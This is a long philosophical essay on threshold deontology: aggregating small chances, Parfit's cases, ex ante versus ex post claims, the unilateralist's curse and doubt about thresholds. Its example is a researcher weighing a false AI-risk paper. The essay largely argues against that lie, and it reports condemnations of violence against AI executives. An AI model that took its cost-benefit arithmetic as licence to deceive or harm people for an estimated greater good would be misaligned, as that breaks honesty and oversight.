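The floor that compares the chance of success with the chance of doing wrong, Δp ≥ f × p, can use the same method if *p* is the expected number of people wronged. But with f at one in 10,000, killing 20,000 people would then require a Δp of at least 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the floor would forbid killing them even if that were certain to save the other eight billion. If *p* is instead the chance of wronging at least one person, the floor permits killing the 20,000 in that case, but it also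 permits killing all the bystanders in the case of the marked balls, even though it forbids killing just one.

For lies, the harm threshold W replaces k. If each lie has a threshold of 100 lives, a thousand lies have a combined threshold of 100,000, so saving an expected 82,000 lives is not enough to justify them. This requires counting lies consistently. A false paper with 5,000 readers could count as one lie or as 5,000 smaller ones, and either count is acceptable. But a liar may not add up the benefits of a long campaign and then count the whole campaign as one lie.

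### When effects do not add

The ratio result assumes that the effects of the acts add up, as they do with the marked balls. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has two rescue cases where they don't. In one, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work together, and only four are available. If the other three take part, each rescuer makes the difference between saving a hundred people and saving nobody. Adding up these differences gives 400 lives, although only a hundred people are in danger.

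Now suppose that each rescuer can join only by telling a lie with a threshold of fifty lives. If the others will lie too, each could justify lying, because her lie would save a hundred lives. But the four lies together have a threshold of 200 lives, and they save only a hundred. This doesn't contradict Huemer's principles, because they cover only acts that are right, or wrong, whether or not the other acts take place.

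In Parfit's other case, four people are enough to rescue a hundred, and a fifth can either join them or save ten other people on his own. Crediting each of the five with an equal share of the hundred lives would make joining worth twenty lives, which implies that he should join and leave the ten to die. That is plainly wrong, since the other four can save the hundred without him. The career estimates that divide the AI safety field's total effect equally among its members can go wrong in the same way.

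The researcher's false finding may work more like the rescue that needs four people than like the marked balls. To keep it credible, she might also have to mislead her co-authors and, later, a regulator. Suppose each of the three lies has a threshold of 100 expected lives, and together they would save 250, but only if she tells them all. If she is going to tell the other two, any one lie looks justified, because adding it saves 250. But the three together have a threshold of 300, which 250 does not meet. She should therefore judge the whole plan before she starts.

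If she starts anyway and tells two lies, the rule oddly permits the third, though it forbade the plan, because the third lie would now save 250 expected lives and only 100 count against it. A deontologist might want the first two lies still to count against her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar thinks expected utility theory needs to change to account for the moral significance of sunk costs, which are costs an agent has already incurred and cannot recover.

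### Act, plan, life or group

When effects add, an act and the plan it belongs to get the same verdict under a ratio threshold, so we need not choose which to judge. With a floor on the probability of success, we do have to choose. Applying the floor to a person's whole life would be perverse. If the floor were 1%, a man who had already killed 9,999 people, each for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, could kill another because his lifetime total would reach 1%, while someone who had never hurt anybody could not kill one person for the same chance.

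Adding up everyone's acts would let the researcher excuse her lie by pointing to 19,999 colleagues who had told similar ones. It is also unclear which colleagues' acts to include, since some may have lied to get promoted and others may have published honest work that would have persuaded developers anyway.

Parfit held that ignoring a very small chance is a mistake when it affects very many people, or when people take it very many times. His example of the first is voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large marginal state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a US presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. Voting is therefore expected to do more good than harm if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

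For the second kind, he imagines nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million chances of disaster. Suppose a hundred reactors have a thousand parts each, and every part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. In ten days the engineers run that risk a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. They could have found their mistake by looking at a single part, because if a catastrophe kills a million people, each part causes one expected death a day.

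Parfit's argument supports counting the researcher's Δp in full, since her act would affect everyone alive. But it doesn't show that a small chance can justify a wrong, because the people in his examples can take small chances seriously without wronging anyone. His voter only has to go to the polls, and his engineers only have to design safer parts.

Parfit also thought in 1984 that we must sometimes judge acts as members of a set. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit said that each acts wrongly because they *together* kill him. Likewise, he thought someone may have a duty to join an effort that helps people, even if her own part helps nobody. The researcher might argue that her lie is one of a set of acts that together make humanity safer.

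Parfit himself gave up this view in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what groups do. He argues that groups don't make decisions beyond those of their members, and that when one person decides, what everyone else does is part of her circumstances.

Other philosophers still disagreed. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Frank Jackson saw no mistake in consequentialists considering only the effects of single acts. It also reports that Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's original position, but thought it committed Parfit to saying that merely taking part in something can matter morally.

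The later view fits constraints better, because a constraint concerns what each person does herself. The researcher should estimate what her colleagues are likely to do, and then what her own lie would add. Her paper adds nothing if a dozen alarming papers have already persuaded the developer, but it may add a great deal if the developer is one paper short of being persuaded. She can't count the 2% that 20,000 liars might achieve in favor of lying, because she is deciding only about her own lie.

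### Eight billion very small claims

The figure of 8,200 expected lives is also a sum of benefits across people. Each of 8.2 billion people gets a one-in-a-million reduction in her risk of death. For someone with forty years left to live, that adds about 21 minutes of life expectancy, whereas the bystander in Draw loses the whole rest of his life.

Many deontologists think we should not simply add up benefits to different people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but then all the passengers will be late. It seems she must stop it, no matter how many passengers there are. One explanation is that no passenger suffers the total of all the delays, so none has a complaint as serious as the man's. Another is that it would be disrespectful to weigh his life against other people's lateness.

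Some theories therefore never add up claims. They compare one person's claim with another's and satisfy the strongest. A threshold deontologist can't accept this, because it would leave her without a threshold. If a million people are about to die, none has a stronger claim to be rescued than the bystander has not to be killed, so only their number could justify killing him. She has to accept a partial limit of the kind Lazar discusses, and add up only the claims that are relevant to the claim on the other side.

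The strength of a claim depends on when we measure it. The strength of an *ex ante* claim depends on how much an act changes a particular person's prospects beforehand. The strength of an *ex post* claim depends on the harm that somebody ends up suffering, whoever that turns out to be. In Draw, everyone has an ex ante claim to a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. On the simplest ex post view, each person who would die if the machine drew the fatal ball has a full claim to be saved from death.

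### Arthur's choice

Curran applies this distinction to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients, who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve it. The expected number of lives saved by the research is

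100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50,

forty more than the operation would save.

On an ex ante view that limits aggregation, Arthur must treat the ten. Treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival, while the alternative reduces the risk to each person in the country by one in two million. Curran argues that these smaller claims are irrelevant by the same test that rules out headaches, because a man would be wrong to let a child choke across the road just to avoid a tiny risk of being run over.

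Arthur is choosing whom to help, and his choice doesn't involve killing anyone. If the small claims are too weak to compete with the patients' claims to treatment, they are surely too weak to justify killing a healthy bystander.

The researcher's case is less clear on the ex ante view. Being misled by a paper may be no worse for an ordinary reader than losing 21 minutes of life expectancy, so the small claims may be relevant to her claim. But an engineer who wastes six months on an imaginary fault loses much more. If nobody could insist on keeping 21 minutes rather than spare a stranger six wasted months, the small claims are irrelevant to the engineer's claim, and the researcher must not publish. The right not to be deceived may also be stronger than the loss it prevents, which would count further against publishing.

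### Objections to each view

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out two objections to ex ante versions of contractualism, the theory that acts are right if we can justify them to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field containing one mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury the mine would cause. Ex ante contractualism discounts each labourer's claim by her 1% chance of injury, which makes it a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine there. Yet you know that somebody will be injured, and it is hard to see why not knowing who should make her claim a hundred times weaker.

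The other objection is that ex ante views seem to allow rules that sacrifice a few people picked at random. Suppose a rule forced a tiny minority to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might have better prospects under this rule, because each person would probably benefit from the research and avoid being a subject. T. M. Scanlon, who developed modern contractualism, originally rejected the ex ante view for this reason.

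Ex post views avoid both results but have trouble with ordinary risks. In Johann Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would protect each child completely with a probability of 999 in 1,000, and otherwise fail, so about a thousand children would die. Most people would choose the second, and so would a sensible child thinking only of herself. But on an ex post view that compares claims one by one, the children who die have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first. (Suikkanen's own proposal lets people object both to harms they suffer and to risks they have had to live under.)

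Curran argues that Arthur must treat the ten patients on an ex post view too. Either all 100 million people in the country die or none of them do, so she discounts each person's claim by the improbability that the donation makes a difference. This leaves each person with one two-millionth of a claim to be saved from death. She then asks whether these discounted claims are relevant to the patients' claims, and concludes that they are not. The research might seem better because a hundred people in the country will die if Arthur treats the patients and fifty if he funds the research, so it prevents forty deaths overall, counting the patients. Curran replies that this count would be right only if the people in the country faced separate risks.

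Testing the claims for relevance before discounting them gives the opposite result. Each citizen's claim is then relevant, because death is as bad for a citizen as for a patient. We can add up all 100 million claims and discount the total, which gives fifty lives against ten. Curran objects that this would make ordinary life impossible. Suppose a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant would shorten many journeys but carry a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. If we treated his possible death as a full claim when deciding what was relevant, no number of shorter journeys could justify the route. One could answer by discounting his claim before the relevance test and the citizens' claims after it, but this would require a reason for treating them differently.

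If someone sets k at 1,000, whether she may kill the bystander in Draw also depends on the order. The last column of this table shows a variant in which killing him would instead remove a separate one-in-a-million risk of death from each of 8.2 billion people, about 8,200 of whom would otherwise die.

| View | Arthur | Draw: everyone dies or nobody does | Draw: separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Treat the ten | May not kill | May not kill |
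| Ex post, discount first | Treat the ten | May not kill | May kill |
| Ex post, discount last | Fund research | May kill | May kill |
| No limit on aggregation | Fund research | May kill | May kill |

The second row is strange because each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both versions of Draw, yet you may kill to prevent 8,200 scattered deaths but not to reduce a shared risk of extinction. Curran defends this kind of difference. If Arthur faced separate risks, he could tell the ten patients that he expected to save about fifty people by letting them die. If the risk were shared, he would have to say that he was almost certain to save nobody, which is a serious thing to tell a dying patient and would be worse to tell the bystander.

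Limiting aggregation also brings back the agglomeration problem. Suppose an AI catastrophe is certain to kill the 100 million unless people prevent it, and two million philanthropists, like Arthur, can each either save ten patients or lower the risk by one in two million. If they all treat patients, 100 million people die, whereas 20 million die if they all fund research. Curran judges a donation by how far it lowers the risk, not by how high the risk was to begin with, though she allows that people who face a high risk might deserve some extra weight. Unless that weight is enormous, each philanthropist must treat his ten patients, and together they let 80 million more people die than they needed to.

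If one donor controlled all the money, funding the research would save each of the 100 million from certain death. Their claims would then be as strong as the patients', and under a theory with a partial limit, she should save them. So under such a theory, whether the 100 million should be saved depends on whether the money is controlled by one donor or divided among two million.

Parfit's example of the wounded men has the same structure. A thousand thirsty men lie in the desert, and each of a thousand people can pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. Parfit thinks everyone should clearly pour. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but calls his three main arguments "highly questionable". One of them is that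 a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. The philanthropists don't need that argument because, as Parfit points out, it isn't plausible that a very small chance is no chance, even if it is plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit.

Curran herself doubts that any theory can consistently stop the train for the unconscious man and also permit us to work on catastrophic risks. A threshold deontologist who limits aggregation can keep her protection for the bystander, but she loses the main advantage of the ratio threshold, that its verdicts don't depend on how anyone groups the acts. She could instead limit aggregation only when deciding whether to wrong someone, and add up small chances freely when deciding whom to help. The philanthropists could then fund the research. But if each of the two million could lower the risk only by killing someone, she would have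 to forbid every killing, even though together they would save fifty people for each person killed. The ratio threshold would also forbid these killings if k is 1,000.

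## Errors in the estimate and doubt about where the threshold lies

Suppose the researcher decides that small chances count in full and that she may add them up across everyone alive. She gets 8,200 expected lives against a threshold of 100 and concludes that she may publish. Even if she is usually a good judge, she has reason to doubt this conclusion, because the calculation concerns her own plan and nobody else has checked it.

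### How often the conclusion is right

Few people who think about breaking a serious moral rule for the greater good are in a situation that justifies it. Suppose that one case in 1,000 truly crosses the threshold, meaning that the agent's evidence, correctly weighed, supports a large enough expected saving. Suppose also that people judge such cases with 95% accuracy. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 cross the threshold, and people recognise 95 of them. The other 99,900 do not cross it, but people mistakenly think that 4,995 of them do. Among those who conclude "it crosses", the proportion who are right is

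95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

For the same reason, most positive results from a good medical test for a rare disease are false alarms. People would have to be 99.9% accurate for the conclusion to be as likely right as wrong.

Nobody has counted these cases, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If one case in twenty crossed the threshold, people with 95% accuracy would be right half the time when they judged that a case had crossed it. The researcher might say that her case belongs to a group in which more cases cross the threshold, because AI could kill everyone. But she is more likely to have misjudged her own effect on the threat than its size. She would need to belong to a group of people who had correctly estimated tiny effects on enormous outcomes, and nobody has a record of such successes.

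She could ask for a second opinion. If another judge is as accurate as she is, makes mistakes independently of hers and agrees with her, the chance that they are right rises from 1.9% to about 27%. A third such judge who also agrees raises it to 87%. But colleagues who share her fears and training probably share her mistakes, so their agreement raises the chance by much less. She also can't easily consult anyone she plans to deceive.

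A 98% chance of being mistaken does not by itself rule out the lie for someone who counts expected lives, because the other 2% may still save enough of them. Suppose the paper would save 8,200 expected lives if her case truly crosses the threshold, and none if it doesn't. Once she has concluded that it does, she should expect to save 95/5,090 of 8,200, or about 153 lives, which is still more than 100. But the paper might also do harm when she is mistaken. If it caused an average of 55 expected deaths in those cases, by raising the chance of extinction by about one in 150 million, the net figure would fall below 100. For a killing, with k at 1,000, 153 expected lives would be far too few even without this harm.

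None of this affects Draw, where the example supplies the chances. It affects anyone who has to estimate them for herself.

### Ten people with the same idea

The researcher is probably not the only person who could publish a false finding. Suppose ten people could, that it would be wrong, and that each independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

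1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With a hundred such people, it is over 99%. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider agents who can each undertake an initiative that would affect all the others. They show that if each agent follows her own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, even if every agent cares only about the common good, because one overoptimistic agent is enough to start it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

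If the researcher learned that nine colleagues had considered the same lie and rejected it, she would have strong evidence that her estimate was too high. Their not having lied would be very weak evidence if the idea had never occurred to them. She usually can't find out which is true, because asking would reveal her plan.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would make people in this position less ready to act alone. This caution need not make the right action much less likely. Suppose all ten people become so cautious that each has only a 0.5% chance of publishing when publishing is wrong, and only a 30% chance when it is right. The chance that somebody publishes then falls from 40% to about 5% if publishing is wrong, but is still 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if it is right. The argument is weaker for someone who really is the only person able to act.

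The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes this principle, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support it. An employee who exposes a cover-up, or a scientist who publishes a result that her whole field dislikes, also does what others in her position would not. But these people give everyone else something to check, so others can correct them if they are wrong, whereas the researcher's lie works only until someone corrects it. Someone could therefore approve of most people who act alone and still object to those who deceive.

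### Distrusting one's own reasons

These calculations treat errors as random, but when people judge their own plans, the errors may mostly be in one direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that evolution has given people a tendency to think they are acting for the good of the group when they are about to benefit themselves. His main example is revolutionaries who sincerely believe they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and are then corrupted by power too. If humans run on "corrupted hardware", as he puts it, then seizing power *seeming* good for everyone is poor evidence that it is. Yudkowsky therefore recommends the seemingly contradictory rule that, for the tribe's sake, nobody should cheat their way into power even when the tribe would benefit. He suggests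 the same rule for murder.

An alarming finding would bring the researcher attention, funding and perhaps a say in policy, whether or not it made anyone safer. If she expected only disgrace, she would have less reason to suspect her own motives. Yudkowsky accepts that the rule depends on the direction of the bias. Creatures who overestimated how much their self-interested acts hurt others would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not *prohibit* the means.

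When philosophers stipulate that killing one person is certain to save five, Yudkowsky also imagines answering that a human being can never have the knowledge the example assumes. He admits that this is a dodge, since the world might force such a choice on someone. He would not object if a well-designed AI, whose estimates were accurate and which power could not corrupt, killed the one. A commenter on the essay noted that philosophers such as Hare had already discussed the idea at length, usually with angels in place of AIs.

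So Yudkowsky's rule is a heuristic rather than a constraint. He calls it consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up", so people adopt it because following it has better results than trusting their judgement. A constraint protects the person whom an act would wrong, so it applies however well the agent reasons. This heuristic protects everyone from the agent's bad reasoning and should therefore have exceptions where her reasoning is reliable. One such case is when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, since you gain little by lying and are unlikely to be wrong about what would happen if you told the truth.

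If the researcher decided that her case is an exception too, she would be relying on the same judgement that, under the rule, she should distrust. She would need independent evidence, such as a record of accurate forecasts about what her papers achieve.

A threshold deontologist can accept both the constraint and the heuristic. The constraint determines how many expected lives would justify the lie, and distrust of her own reasoning lowers her estimate of how many the lie would save. She should not both raise the threshold because people misjudge these cases and lower her estimate for the same reason, since that would count one worry twice.

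A firm rule against lying also makes people easier to trust. If safety researchers lied whenever they thought the expected benefit was high enough, readers would have to guess an author's estimate of Δp before relying on a safety paper. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In the week of the collapse, a widely read forum post that linked to Yudkowsky's essay declared fraud unacceptable even in the service of effective altruism.

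### What people who fear extinction have said

In 2025 and 2026, people who fear that AI will cause extinction had to say publicly whether they thought that fear could justify violence. On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. No one was injured. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

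Others gave practical reasons for opposing violence. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that PauseAI's chief executive worried it would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Another group, Stop AI, said it had removed co-founders over "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore said that "Violence will not help", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. In the forum post *You can't trust violence* (2026), an advocate argues that violence would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and make international cooperation harder. In 2025, the same advocate had warned AI companies' security teams about an activist who went missing after seeming to threaten violence.

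Yudkowsky gave the most detailed argument of this kind in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He thinks only an international ban could stop people from building superhuman AI, because a system built in any country could kill everyone. If one company stopped, its researchers would move to others. He says shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. So he thinks it doesn't matter how sure you are that the danger is real, just as being certain that your child has cancer wouldn't make killing puppies a cure.

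So a high chance of extinction does not imply a high Δp. He was writing about violence, but his argument also applies to the researcher. Her estimate assumed that one developer's delay would remove 1% of the risk. If he is right that stopping one company changes almost nothing, 1% is far too high, and she would do better to give governments honest evidence for a law. But a short delay might still give governments time to agree on a law, so his argument is a reason to think her Δp is very small rather than zero.

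*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that even people who think extinction is nearly certain have a lot to lose, because raising its chance from 98% to 99% would still be catastrophic. With 8.2 billion people alive, that one percentage point is 82 million expected deaths. The post also warns that after violence, AI companies would probably shut out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns. They might well do the same after a fraud.

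These practical reasons all depend on the facts. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, but says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He exempts the state's enforcement of the law. He also explains that many people say only that violence wouldn't work because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong, so only its uselessness needs arguing. He quotes critics who think that anyone who truly expected extinction would resort to violence, and that those who refuse must be cowards or insincere. These critics are in effect using the size-of-threat reading, on which a large enough danger permits almost anything. Yudkowsky replies that violence would not reduce the danger, while Mowshowitz's objection would apply even if it did.

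A threshold deontologist could agree with Mowshowitz in every realistic case without accepting his "No exceptions". He gives her less support on lying, which is a much smaller wrong than violence. Someone can believe political violence is always wrong and still think some lies are justified, so the researcher can't settle her own case by noting that people who share her fears reject violence.

### One more person in danger

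Even if the researcher's estimate were perfect, she would have to compare it with a threshold, and Alexander objects that any choice of threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 people justifies killing someone and saving 999 does not, then one more person in danger turns a murder into a permissible act, even if that person wandered into danger by accident. According to Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are ad hoc, because deontologists add them to escape devastating counterexamples and nothing else in the theory would lead anyone to expect them.

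The objection is at least as troubling when only the probability changes. In Device, with a million people in the city and k at 1,000, you may kill the bystander for a 0.1% chance of stopping the device but not for a 0.0999% chance. If the device threatened all 8.2 billion people, raising Δp by one in 8.2 billion would be enough to go from 999 expected lives to the threshold of 1,000. No one could detect that change, yet it would make killing permissible without putting any extra person's life at stake, as the original objection does.

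One reply is that the threshold is vague. Losing a single hair never takes a man from clearly not bald to clearly bald, yet some men are bald. Similarly, five lives may be clearly too few to justify a killing and a million clearly enough, with a wide range in between where neither verdict is clear. One more life, or a tiny rise in probability, then never takes an act from clearly forbidden to clearly permitted. But an agent in the middle of the range still has to choose, and the vagueness of the threshold doesn't help her. It also doesn't answer the charge that thresholds are ad hoc, because it explains only why nobody can find the exact number, not why a theory of constraints should have a threshold at all.

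The other reply treats a constraint as a heavy reason instead of a barrier that disappears at the threshold. The reason against killing weighs as much as 1,000 lives, and each expected life saved, including the thousandth, adds the same small amount to the other side. Mistakes near the threshold are also small on this view, because killing one person to save 999 is wrong by a margin of only one life.

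Hurd thinks that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on a more basic issue about deontology, which seems to be what kind of reason a constraint provides. If a constraint excludes every opposing reason, it is odd that those reasons should start to count once there are enough of them. If a constraint is instead a heavy reason, we would expect that something could outweigh it.

Alexander could answer that the verdict still changes abruptly even if the weights don't. At 999 the agent has committed a murder, and at 1,000 he has acted permissibly. Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a constraint makes this less stark, since the agent wrongs his victim in both cases. Alexander could also ask why the weight is exactly 1,000. But people manage to weigh promises against inconvenience, even though nobody can say exactly how much inconvenience justifies breaking one.

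### Doubt about k

An error of one life may not matter much, but a threshold deontologist could be wrong about k by a factor of a hundred. She might also suspect that the absolutists are right. Suppose that, in Draw, she has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.4 that k is 100, 0.35 that k is 10,000, and 0.25 that absolutism is true. Killing the bystander would save 8,200 expected lives, which is enough if k is 100, but not if k is 10,000 or absolutism is true.

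She could act on the likeliest verdict. The two views that forbid the killing have a combined credence of 0.6, so she would refuse. The likeliest *theory*, that k is 100, would instead permit the killing. Following the likeliest theory is a bad policy, because the result depends on how one counts theories. If she divided her 0.4 credence in k = 100 equally between k = 90 and k = 110, the likeliest theory would be that k is 10,000, and she would have to refuse, although both of the smaller values permit the killing.

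Counting verdicts avoids that problem but leaves out how strongly each theory supports its verdict. If k is 100, the killing saves 82 times as many lives as required. If k is 10,000, it saves 82% of the number required, so it falls short by a much smaller margin. To take account of this, she could maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the overall strength of the reasons for it. She would multiply each theory's figure for an act by her credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total.

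Let refusing count as zero, and suppose that a life saved is worth the same on every theory. Killing the bystander then scores 8,200 − 100 = 8,100 if k is 100, and 8,200 − 10,000 = −1,800 if k is 10,000. Together these contribute

0.4 × 8,100 − 0.35 × 1,800 = 2,610

in favour of killing. The result now depends on what score to give the killing under absolutism. If the score is minus infinity, she must refuse, but she would also have to refuse if her credence in absolutism were one in a million. Anyone with the slightest doubt would then have to behave like an absolutist. If she uses a finite score instead, killing comes out ahead unless that score is below −10,440, and absolutists can't tell her which finite number to use, because they don't think any is large enough.

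She also had no good reason to assume that a life saved is worth the same on every theory. The theories may instead agree about how bad a killing is, counted here as −1, and disagree about how much saved lives offset it. If k is 100, each life saved is worth 0.01, so the act scores 82 − 1 = 81. If k is 10,000, it scores 0.82 − 1 = −0.18. For an absolutist, saved lives do nothing to offset a killing, so the act scores −1. The table compares these two assumptions with a third, which makes the stakes equal on every theory by counting a verdict for the killing as 1 and a verdict against it as −1.

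| What is the same on every theory | k = 100 (credence 0.4) | k = 10,000 (credence 0.35) | Absolutism (credence 0.25) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life saved | 8,100 | −1,800 | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |
| Badness of a killing | 81 | −0.18 | −1 | About 32 |
| Strength of a verdict | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Her credences are the same in every row, yet she should kill the bystander on the second assumption and refuse on the others. The value of k is the weight of a killing relative to lives saved within a single theory. To add up scores from different theories, she also needs to know how much a life or a killing matters on one theory compared with another, which no value of k determines.

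She could avoid these comparisons if none of the theories required her to kill. Under Lazar's RJ rule, a chance of saving lives may justify a killing without requiring it. Refusing would then be permissible whichever theory was true, so it would carry no risk of doing wrong, while killing would be permissible only if k were 100. Under his COST rule, she would have a duty to kill if k were 100, so she would risk doing wrong whether she killed or refused.

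Doubt about the threshold matters less for the false report while the researcher believes it would save 8,200 expected lives, since any plausible threshold for a lie is well below that. It matters much more once she allows for her own unreliability and the figure drops to 153. Suppose she is equally unsure whether the threshold is 100 or 200, and treats a life saved as worth the same either way. The expected benefit of publishing then exceeds the average threshold by 153 − 150 = 3 lives. She should not publish if, in the cases where she is mistaken, the paper would lose an average of four expected lives by raising the chance of extinction by about one in two billion.
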